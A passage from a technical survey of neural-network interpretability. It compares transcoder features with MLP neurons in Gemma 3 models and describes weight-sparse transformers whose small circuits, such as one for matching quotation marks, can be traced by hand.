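The most direct reply from researchers who work with learned features partly supports the neuron side. In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the features of 13 public transcoders with the neurons of the MLPs they imitate. They treated each gated neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations. When the gate is wide open, $\mathrm{Swish}(g)$ is close to $g$, so

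$$m\approx gu=\tfrac14\big[(g+u)^2-(g-u)^2\big]$$

Large positive activations therefore depend mainly on the sum of the gate and linear input weights, and large negative ones on the difference.

A transcoder feature counted as a neuron feature if its input and output vectors both had a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these features made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary, depending on model size, but accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations. They were rare in early layers. At a cosine of 0.7, about half of a vector's squared length still lies in other directions, but in most of the transcoders these features formed a visibly separate cluster.

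The remaining features were less stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B from different random starts. Of about a million features in a dictionary, only 22,000 recurred in the second run, and about half of those were neuron features. In one of their two training setups, many of the other features had stayed close to their random starting directions.

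Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because a transcoder approximates a function that is itself a sum over neurons. Copying the most active neurons is an obvious solution, and it is available from any random initialization. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a few per cent of GPT-2's neurons recur when the model itself is retrained. The agreement therefore supports neurons as units of what a given MLP computes, but it isn't evidence that they are the natural units for concepts.

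Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested neurons as a replacement for the MLP. They kept roughly the 50 strongest activations at each token, set the rest to zero and passed the result through a trained linear map. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original than a transcoder did, even though the transcoder reproduced the MLP's output vector more accurately. Some of that extra accuracy apparently doesn't affect the predictions. The neurons did badly on both measures without the trained map, so their advantage over the transcoder depends on it.

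Transcoders did better than neurons on narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the strongest example for the best transcoder feature contained the phrase 76% of the time, while the strongest example for the best neuron almost never did. These neurons still had an average AUROC of 0.988 on the same phrases, another case in which a unit separates a rare concept well without responding specifically to it. Neurons' strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, but neurons were noticeably harder to interpret across the whole range of activations.

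In one example, Gemma translated the Russian word for "red" using three neurons that each responded to several things. The transcoder combined two to four neurons at a time into features that responded only to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that transcoders can separate some of the concepts mixed together in single neurons, though they aren't sure to what extent the original model represents such features. They tested interpretability only with automated measures.

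### Training models with few connections

Researchers can also train a model to have readable neurons, instead of looking for better units in a finished model. Bricken and colleagues tried this by forcing few neurons to be active at once, and concluded that it would not work. To explain why, they consider one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features that each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx0.82$, because the model has to guess among the other three when the neuron is off. If it fires for two, the loss is $\ln 2\approx0.69$. Training therefore favours a polysemantic neuron, even without superposition.

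Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the weights instead. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, until about one in 1,000 remained in their sparsest models. They also kept about a quarter of the activations at each location. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few residual-stream coordinates. The axes of the residual stream, which are interchangeable in ordinary models, also become meaningful, because rotating them would make the mostly zero weight matrices dense.

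They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target accuracy, with everything else frozen at its average over the training data. Circuits in the sparse model had about 16 times fewer connections than those in an ordinary model with the same overall prediction loss. Removing a circuit severely harmed performance on its task.

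The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. A search for the second neuron's highest activations would show only double marks, but it has so few connections that a reader can trace its whole function.

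Understanding a circuit this well made it possible to predict a failure. Another model closes nested lists by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, so a longer list should dilute the signal. The model did make more mistakes on longer lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

Even in these models, only some of the nodes that Gao and colleagues examined had a single meaning across all of the training data. They chose three circuits that looked simple and studied each by hand for about a day. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

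Weight-sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues had not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable. They doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps that translate between the two sets of activations at every layer. The results are preliminary, and the maps are a kind of sparse autoencoder, so an explanation of the ordinary model would again depend on a learned approximation.
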